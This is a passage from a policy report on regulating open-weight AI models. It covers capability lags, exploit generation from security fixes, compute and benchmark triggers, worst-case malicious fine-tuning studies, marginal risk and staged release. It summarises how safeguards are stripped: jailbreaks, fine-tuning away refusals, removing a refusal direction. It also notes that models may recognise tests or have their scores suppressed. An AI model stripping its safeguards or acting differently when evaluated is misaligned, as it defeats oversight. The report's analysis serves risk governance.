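| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
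| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. Developers can train toward a public benchmark because they know what it contains, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by more on private tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% against 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 41.7% against 78.0%. The wider gap on PortBench may come partly from the task, since rewriting a whole program is a longer job than repairing a fault.

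The comparison also understates the full lag because it leaves out unreleased models. Closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch can score only models with enough public test results. But defenders can't use a closed model to prepare until they have access to it, so their useful time starts then.

The gap also varies by skill, which a single number doesn't show. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known security flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both at building attacks from flaws. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed 3 at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was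 Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones. A government that waited for open models to match closed ones in every skill would miss the skills in which they had already caught up.

### Distillation and other ways of catching up

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer can send a closed model a very large number of questions and train on the replies, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic and the White House have accused Chinese developers of doing this without permission. If open models were catching up mainly through distillation, closed developers could lengthen the lag by policing user accounts more strictly.

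An April 2026 White House memorandum said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and appear comparable only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a position between the two in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). He argues that distillation helps Chinese developers but that new rules against it would not decide who leads, because these developers also have plenty of talent and enough computing power to follow established methods. He agrees that they focus somewhat more on benchmark scores, which help them raise money, and that closed models are more dependable in ways the scores don't capture.

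GLM-5.3 supports the view that copying is only part of the explanation. Z.ai, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the model's improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. Axios reports that this training included practising hacking tasks in controlled environments. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute then found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled. The results of such practice can be checked automatically, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails. Some of the training material may still have come from closed models, but a ban on distillation would not stop developers from training models through this kind of practice.

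A released model's lag therefore isn't fixed. Other well-equipped groups could train the published weights further in a similar way, so a model that is seven months behind when released may soon have a more capable derivative.

Lambert expects closed developers to eventually widen their lead. They can learn from their many paying users' daily work. He also thinks Chinese open-weight developers may run short of money from late 2026, which would show in their models three to nine months later. This is a business forecast, and the gap had not clearly widened when he wrote. A rule that assumed any particular lag would need regular revision.

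### From rented servers to home computers

A second delay separates the release of a leading open-weight model from the day when ordinary people can run something as good at home, where no rental company can notice abuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

The most dangerous models are still too large to run in most homes, but a small criminal group could run them. Z.ai has also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter version that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as free for anyone to use under a permissive licence. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn estimates that the hardware to run it costs $5,000 to $15,000.

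Renting a model is also cheap. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could partly make up for a cheaper model's weakness by running it many more times.

### What defenders do with the time

Anthropic first gave its closed model Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After getting access, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*).

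Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives as much credit to its engineers' better techniques for directing such models and filtering what they report as to the model itself. An organisation without such engineers would have gained less from the same few months.

Finding a flaw is also only the start. Someone has to write a fix, and users have to install it. For a flaw that an open-weight model could exploit, the preparation succeeds only if

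*time to get access + time to find + time to fix + time to install < lag*

Suppose open models trail closed ones by six months. A browser maker gets access to a closed model after one month, spends two months finding and fixing a flaw, and delivers the fix to nearly all its users within another month. It finishes two months before the comparable open model appears. A hospital whose equipment receives software updates once a year may still be exposed half a year after the open model appears, even if the manufacturer fixed the flaw just as fast.

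Fixes can also help attackers. When a developer publishes a fix to open-source code, anyone can study the change and work out the flaw, and users remain vulnerable until they receive the update. In tests Anthropic had run by June 2026, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built full attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

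By autumn an open-weight model could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3 against the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The model broke all six. Each attack let a malicious web page read files from a visitor's computer and cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project, including the preparatory work, cost more than $100,000, so the $1,000 figure applies to someone who already has a working set-up. Attacks on Chrome failed despite similar spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

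Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already issue updates weekly, but the fastest successful attack took 12 hours. The many fixes that early access makes possible therefore also carry risk until users install them. A few months' delay helps most with software that updates automatically and much less with old equipment that nobody maintains.

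### Who gains from wide release in cybersecurity

Z.ai argues for publishing on the grounds that early access reaches too few people. Large companies get into restricted programmes, but small security teams and volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software often do not. Baptista and Chen, reporting the launch of GLM-5.3 for Reuters, describe it as a challenge to the restricted-access approach that Mythos represents. The industry letter makes a similar argument about defenders in general.

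Some practical evidence supports this. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the frontier. Hugging Face also used the model to investigate its break-in.

The largest discoveries are weaker evidence for public release than they appear. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). But Z.ai announced these results before it published the weights. Like the Glasswing discoveries, they show what a capable model can do for defenders when its developer or chosen partners use it. Public weights help defenders whom no developer has chosen,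 and nobody has yet counted the flaws those defenders have fixed.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the open model is the greater danger because criminals can use it unobserved. He thinks most of the criminal economy would gain from a tireless assistant for ordinary tasks, such as getting into a network, staying there and moving between computers, and isn't waiting for help with any one difficult task. If he is right, an open model can be useful to criminals without matching the best closed models, so the lag matters less than whether the model can do these ordinary tasks well enough.

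Criminals are interested in open models. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards, a security consultant told Axios. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. Their employer, Anthropic, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to publish that comparison.

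Attacks by people using AI agents then rose sharply. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised-access breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*.

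The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but does not prove that the release was the cause. The resold access shows that some attackers still used models under a company's control, and many of the Japanese breaches are only thought to involve AI. The British centre also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, which is encouraging for organisations able to follow it.

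The disagreement then depends on how quickly attackers and defenders can adapt. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Each is right about some defenders. A browser fix protects hundreds of millions of people at once, which no attacker can match, but a hospital with old equipment gains little from a tool that finds flaws it cannot repair.

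Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains overall, and the other evidence does not settle the question. That evidence does give a reason to delay releasing a model with a large new hacking ability rather than release it immediately. During the delay, defenders can repair the most widely used software, and the smaller teams lose only some months of access. The benefit shrinks as the months pass and the easy repairs run out, so the same evidence gives little support for withholding such a model forever.

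### Why biology is different

There is far less evidence on the lag in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking tests, and none of the measurements in the table covers biology separately. General science tests show a small gap. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. But most leading models now score above 90%, so the test no longer separates them well. It also doesn't measure how well a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

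CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models it tested, and in more detail. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not correctness, so the result is better evidence about the model's safeguards than about how dangerous it is.

A few months' delay would help defenders more against software attacks than against a new virus. A software company can send a fix to every user overnight, but Amodei warns that a defence against a new virus could take years. Defenders could still use six months of warning to improve disease surveillance or tighten checks on companies that sell genetic material, but this would not remove the vulnerability. Attackers face delays too, because they need materials, equipment and practical skill that model weights can't supply. Those obstacles offer some protection regardless of the lag, and delaying a release doesn't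 strengthen them.

Wide release also helps biological defenders less than it helps software defenders. Software security depends on many scattered people, including unpaid volunteers, whom a developer would struggle to identify in advance, whereas most vaccine research takes place in laboratories that a developer can find and vet. Restricted access could therefore meet much of the need in biology. Independent researchers and laboratories in poorer countries would lose more from restricted access, because vetting schemes tend to favour well-known institutions.

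Hacking and biology therefore need different rules, rather than one standard delay of several months. A delay gives defenders time to fix many of the vulnerabilities a hacker would exploit. For a model that could substantially help someone start a pandemic, the same delay mostly postpones the danger. Its developer would need a better reason to release it than that time has passed, such as, perhaps, good evidence that the model never acquired the dangerous knowledge.

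## Testing whether a model is dangerous enough to trigger duties

Gathering that kind of evidence is slow and expensive, and no regulator could demand it for every model posted online. A rule therefore needs a trigger, meaning a measurable fact about a model that brings duties into force. The main candidates are the amount of computing used in training, scores on standard benchmarks, and results of tests for particular dangerous abilities. Compute and benchmark scores are easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Tests for dangerous abilities are more closely related to it but take far more work.

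### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common estimate is

*compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

One example is Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released on 15 July 2026. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), it has 975 billion parameters but uses 41 billion of them to process each token. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* reports that Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

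A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against the hardware the developer used. A compute trigger also covers large models whose dangerous abilities nobody has thought to test for. These are good reasons to use compute thresholds in law, as several governments do.

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final phase of training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Inkling therefore benefited from computing that Moonshot had paid for but that isn't counted in Inkling's total. A modifier who starts from published weights benefits even more from earlier computing. Training methods also improve, so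 a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models.

Developers can easily avoid compute triggers. If duties began at 10²⁵ operations, Thinking Machines could have avoided them by cutting its training data by 11%, to 40 trillion tokens, which might hardly have affected the model. A developer could also replace some of its raw text with a smaller amount of better text written by a stronger model.

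### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Benchmarks measure what a model can do regardless of how its developer trained it, so they can catch the distilled and heavily fine-tuned models that a compute trigger misses. They are also cheap enough to run on many models. For example, Inkling's model card compares Inkling with five other open models and three closed ones on about two dozen measures.

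General benchmarks can rank models in the wrong order for danger. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, the card lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.1% and Claude Fable 5 at 92.6%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Gemini 54.2%. A trigger based on the science test would have treated Gemini as the greater concern, although Anthropic restricted Fable's sister model, Mythos 5, to vetted partners because of its hacking ability.

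Developers currently want high scores, and some train toward public tests to get them. The LessWrong essay *how far behind are open models* estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If high scores triggered duties, developers would have a reason to seek low scores instead. They could test the model without useful tools, or train it to refuse the questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them.

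A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the ability to recognise tests increases predictably with model size. A regulator therefore can't assume that a test that worked on small models will work equally well on large ones.

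Safety benchmarks are an even worse trigger for open-weight models. On FORTRESS, which includes adversarial requests for harmful help, Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 36.0%, where higher is safer. This difference matters to a business that uses either model as shipped, but it matters little once an attacker has trained away the refusals.

### Tests of dangerous capability

Developers can instead test for the dangerous ability itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main methods: giving the model automatically marked tasks, asking experts to get dangerous help from it, and running an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. An uplift trial comes closest to measuring real danger because it includes the mistakes people make when they follow a model's advice.

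The test result depends on who is attacking. A model that gives a novice almost no useful help may still save a trained team months of work. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. The description would cover six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without it, a developer can manipulate the result by assuming a weak attacker or by stopping once its own attempts fail.

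These tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests cannot show an AI system is safe. That month Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

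Thorough tests are also too expensive to run on every model. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning attacks take a lot of computing power and that new models keep appearing in many different designs. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden.

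Compute and benchmark scores are cheap to measure, so the regulator should use them to decide which developers must run the expensive tests. Either high compute or a high benchmark score should be enough to require testing, so that a developer would have to game both to escape it. The more demanding duties should depend on what the tests find. The regulator also needs the power to order a test of a smaller model when there is specific evidence of danger.

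Large developers already separate, to some extent, the decision that a model is dangerous from the decision whether to release it. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes the level of ability at which a model could enable extreme harm from the level of remaining risk at which its developer may deploy it. A developer that keeps its weights private can still deploy a model that reaches the first level if its filters and monitoring reduce the risk enough. A developer that publishes weights has far fewer ways to reduce that risk.

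### What a skilled modifier could get from the weights

Developers can reasonably test a closed model in the form customers will use, with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place. Testing an open-weight model that way mostly measures safeguards that users can remove. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to measure what a well-resourced team with access to the weights could make the model do, and they count an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower score than a closed one.

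Suppose a model that scores 60 on some biology test could substantially help a novice make a pathogen. A closed model scores 50 in the form customers use, which is below that threshold, and its developer can watch for attempts to get more out of it. An open-weight model also scores 50 as released, but a skilled team might raise that to 62 by training it to comply with harmful requests, giving it a search tool and training it on laboratory problems. Only the open-weight model would therefore trigger the stricter duties.

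If the developer has already tested the modified version, the threshold should not also drop by the full 12 points, because that would count the same danger twice. A smaller margin is still sensible, because attackers will have better methods in a few years.

The test should assume that an expert team will modify the model, even when the feared attacker is a novice. Few people have that expertise, but novices can use any altered version that such a team posts.

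### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran this kind of test before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not train an equally good model from scratch but could do a great deal of further training. The researchers took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best internal methods on gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two versions.

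They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to answer several collections of specialist questions. They had another model, o3, insert errors into laboratory instructions and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they gave it 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

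OpenAI's main standard was its own High threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. The company had judged o3, one of its strongest closed models at the time, to be below High in both fields.

| Test | What it measures | Result for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the expert level of about 20%; the released version refused and scored zero |
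| Tacit knowledge | Practical details that experts know but rarely write down | One point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Below the expert level of 54%, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in 52 unpublished laboratory procedures | Below experts and o3, but significantly above the other open models |
| Four SecureBio tests | Work with pathogens, molecular biology and virology | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
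| Professional hacking challenges | Breaking into single vulnerable systems | Slight improvement, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | Carrying out a multi-step attack | Zero without hints, as for every model tested |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the help with biology available from open models but would not substantially advance it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

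Malicious training made much more difference in biology than in hacking. In biology, most of the improvement came from ending refusals and adding the browser. On the hacking tests, gpt-oss had never refused, and the browser turned up useful information only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network so many would probably attract attention.

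The gpt-oss hacking result does not show that fine-tuning adds little to hacking ability in general. A year later, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3's extra hacking ability came entirely from further training of an existing base model. However, Z.ai had far more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and it started with a stronger model.

The study could have missed danger because its training data was fairly small and contained no examples of unknown flaws in real software, and its tools were simple. The researchers also did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had removed before pretraining. They found little difference between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full amount of biology data, and took this as a sign that restoring the documents would not bring quick gains.

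OpenAI took another shortcut by not maliciously fine-tuning the rival open models. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could already get from them, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. This makes the finding that gpt-oss added little fairly believable, even though it comes mostly from the company that wanted to release the model. The evidence that gpt-oss was safe in absolute terms is weaker. The model performed about as well as o3 on the SecureBio tests, and OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology.

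### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three sets of internal tests that the company ran on Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, before publishing their weights. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and checked whether the models could apply what they knew in realistic settings. The second covered general misuse, including tasks in which the models acted through software tools. The third paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

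Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of Thinking Machines' rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase danger beyond what existing open models allowed. Those that examined Inkling's safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

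Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. It concluded that these versions gave no new help and performed about as well as existing open models.

Thinking Machines' outside testing was broader than OpenAI's, but its worst-case study was probably less demanding. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, not to become better at biology or hacking. In OpenAI's study, some of the improvement in biology came from greater ability, which a test of compliance alone would miss. The omission is significant because Thinking Machines is concentrating on customisation, according to Axios, and many buyers will have the skill and tools to train the model further.

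Thinking Machines also published no scores from the study, so outsiders cannot tell how close the altered models came to a dangerous level. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called Inkling's model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs". The study's conclusion is still plausible, because Inkling was clearly behind GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, on the public tests in the card. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. On a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 40.1%.

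Testing did not delay the release of Inkling-Small much. Willison reported on 16 July that Thinking Machines was still testing the model and would publish its weights when it finished. According to the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), it released them on 30 July, 15 days after the larger model.

Few developers test open-weight models in a way that fits their risks. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. It proposes four approaches (PE1 to PE4) and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

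That finding is the best argument for making tests compulsory. OpenAI and Thinking Machines chose to test their models, and both found reasons to release them. But a developer that expects a bad result can currently skip the tests.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied heavily on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave an early and influential account of how to apply the idea to open models. They object to treating every dangerous answer from a model as a danger the model created, because withholding the weights protects nobody if the same answer is on Wikipedia.

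Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing the added risk from open models has six steps. An assessor identifies a specific threat, works out how serious it is without open models, and examines existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may be sound but is not enough by itself to show added risk.

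This method can show that the added risk is low or considerable, depending on the misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had similar tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk from sexual images made without consent to be considerable, because open image models let people with no expertise create pictures of a specific person and the victims had few good defences.

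The hacking judgement dates from February 2024 and would need reassessing now that open models can build attacks on a current browser. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes. They had assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that AI would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. They also say that their method doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

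Marginal risk is a fair basis for many decisions because it is easier to measure than total risk and prevents a regulator from imposing heavy duties on a weak model just because people could misuse it. But a model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use.

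### The rising baseline

A post-AI baseline rises with each release. Suppose the risk of some kind of attack starts at 100 units, and ten developers in turn release models that each add 2% to the risk before them. After *n* releases the risk is

*risk(n) = 100 × 1.02ⁿ*

Each release adds 2%, so a value that starts at 100 rises to 102 after the first release, 104.04 after the second and about 121.9 after the tenth. The total increase is about 22%, rather than 20%, because each release adds 2% of a larger amount.

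Under a rule that forbids any release from adding more than 5% to what is already available, all ten would pass, and so would the next 25, though by then the risk would have doubled. If the rule instead allowed a total increase of 10% over the starting level, the fifth release would break it by raising the level to 110.4. The 2% increase per release is invented, but the number of releases is plausible, since RAND's survey covered 37 model families in 16 months.

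Tests would probably not detect such small steps. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several percentage points wide on some measures. A model that added 2% could easily appear to add nothing, and ten honest developers could each report no measurable increase. The paper warns that a series of open releases could push the available capability to High or beyond without any single clear jump, and recommends considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

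Competition makes the problem worse. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these frameworks allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework requires it to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the competitor. Without conditions like these, companies could lower their safeguards to the level of the least careful developer.

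Real risk may not rise as smoothly as in the example. Better defences can reduce it between releases, and one model that crosses an important threshold could add more risk than all the others combined. Both are reasons to measure total risk regularly.

### If a release adds nothing

Defenders of open release have a strong counterargument when an equally capable model is already available for download. Withholding another one takes nothing away from attackers, but it deprives honest users of a model that may be cheaper, better documented or better suited to their language. Thinking Machines makes essentially this case for Inkling, noting that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous fields.

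The reply is right if the release adds no risk of misuse, but that is harder to establish than it may seem from a similar test score. Williams and colleagues say it requires that attackers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more in combination.

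For open weights, it matters how easily people can switch to a new model. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory. A new model that matched Inkling's hacking ability and ran on an ordinary gaming computer would not raise the best score on any benchmark, but it would give many more people access to that ability. Thinking Machines says it considered accessibility and ease of customisation as well as capability, which is the right approach.

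Regulators should also compare a new model with models that people can download. For an attacker, a closed model of equal ability is a poor substitute if its developer monitors use and can cut off access. If regulators counted closed models as already available, developers could use each advance in closed models to justify an open release without those controls.

Accidents are different because they depend on how many people use a model. Williams and colleagues give the example of harmful health advice. A second model that gives equally bad advice can still harm people who would never have used the first. So a developer can't excuse a fault in a product aimed at the public by pointing to an existing model with the same fault.

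A rule could use two measurements to account for both what a new model adds and the rising baseline. The first would compare the new model, after malicious fine-tuning, with the best downloadable models after the same treatment. If it added little, its developer would face light duties. The second would compare everything available now with what was available on a fixed date, such as the end of 2023. Once the total increase passed a set limit, each new release would be allowed to add less, and governments would have to do more to strengthen defences. A model that added nothing could still be released, because blocking it would not reduce the total.

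No single developer can do the second measurement well. It requires testing many competitors' models with their safeguards removed, and OpenAI, despite its resources, did not do this even for the three open models it used for comparison. Public institutes such as CAISI and AISI, which already test leading open models after release, are better placed to keep the running total.

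## Widening access in stages, from vetted researchers to the public

When test results leave doubt about a model, its developer has options between keeping the weights and giving them to everyone. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer must often decide which channel to use, and they recommend restricted or staged release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions. Staged release means widening access step by step and deciding at each step whether to go further. Each step gives recipients more freedom and leaves the developer with less control.

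| Step | What the recipient can do | What the developer can still see or stop | Duties that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | Send requests and read the answers | Sees every request; can filter, refuse and close accounts | Identity checks for the most dangerous abilities; reporting of flaws |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Retrain a copy that stays on the developer's computers | Sees the training data and later requests; can delete the copy | Checks on identity and purpose; tests of the retrained copy |
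| Weights for vetted researchers | Read, alter and run the whole model in private | Knows who holds a copy; cannot see what they do with it | Secure storage, no onward sharing, reporting of findings and leaks |
| Gated download | The same, after giving a name and accepting terms | Has a list of recipients and can warn them | Identity checks, licence terms, current contact details |
| Unrestricted release | The same, anonymously | Sees only what people post in public | Testing and documentation before release; warnings afterward |

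A developer can combine these steps or take them in another order. For example, it might sell a monitored service to millions of people while ten laboratories hold the weights. It can also stop partway. Thinking Machines, which set out a staged path on 31 July 2026, does not treat publishing the weights as the automatic last step.

### What people can do without the file

Monitored use is enough for much defensive work. A security team can ask a hosted model to search its code for flaws, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners did, and a tester can try to talk the model into giving dangerous help. Ordinary users need few duties because the developer can watch for abuse itself. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting software flaws. Requiring registered users to report any unknown flaw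 they find to the software's maintainers would also be reasonable.

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies data and training instructions, and the provider trains the model on its own computers and keeps the resulting weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, which lets customers choose their own data, write their own training procedure and set the formula that scores the model's errors. The company thinks this provides most of the benefits of openness. It has a commercial interest in that view, but it gives good examples of work that doesn't require the customer to hold the weights. The winning team in an AI security contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into classifiers that check content against a written policy.

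A customer can train away a model's refusals on the provider's computers as well as at home. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning services can override safeguards even in closed models. The provider should therefore inspect the training data, test the retrained copy before the customer uses it, and keep a separate filter on requests and answers that the customer's training cannot change. A provider that does none of this loses much of the control that withholding the weights was meant to preserve.

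### Which research needs the weights

Researchers can use a hosted service to measure dangerous abilities, run uplift trials, search for wording that defeats the safeguards, and study how a model affects its users. Repeating an old experiment is harder because the developer may have replaced the model. Developers could solve most of this problem by promising to keep a fixed version running for several years.

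Other work requires access to the model's internals. Thinking Machines gives three examples of what researchers learned about refusal training from open weights. Zou and colleagues used a model's internal calculations to find strings of text that make it comply with harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's internal activity, and that removing it eliminates most refusals. Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mainly changes the first few word fragments of an answer. Tests of tamper resistance also need the weights, since an ordinary service does not let customers prune a model or merge it with another.

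These examples are stronger evidence for giving researchers access to some models' weights than for giving them access to the newest models' weights. All three groups worked on models that anyone could already download, and most questions about how refusal works in general don't require a frontier model. Researchers need the weights of a new and possibly dangerous model to answer questions about that model specifically, such as whether its developer's data filtering worked or how easily an attacker could break its safeguards.

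Even then, the file may not have to leave the developer's computers. Visiting researchers could run their own code there, read and change the model's internals, and take away only their results. This is slower, and it lets the developer watch people who may be about to criticise it. A public body such as the AI Security Institute could host the work instead, which would add one well-guarded copy rather than dozens.

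### What a researcher who holds the weights should have to do

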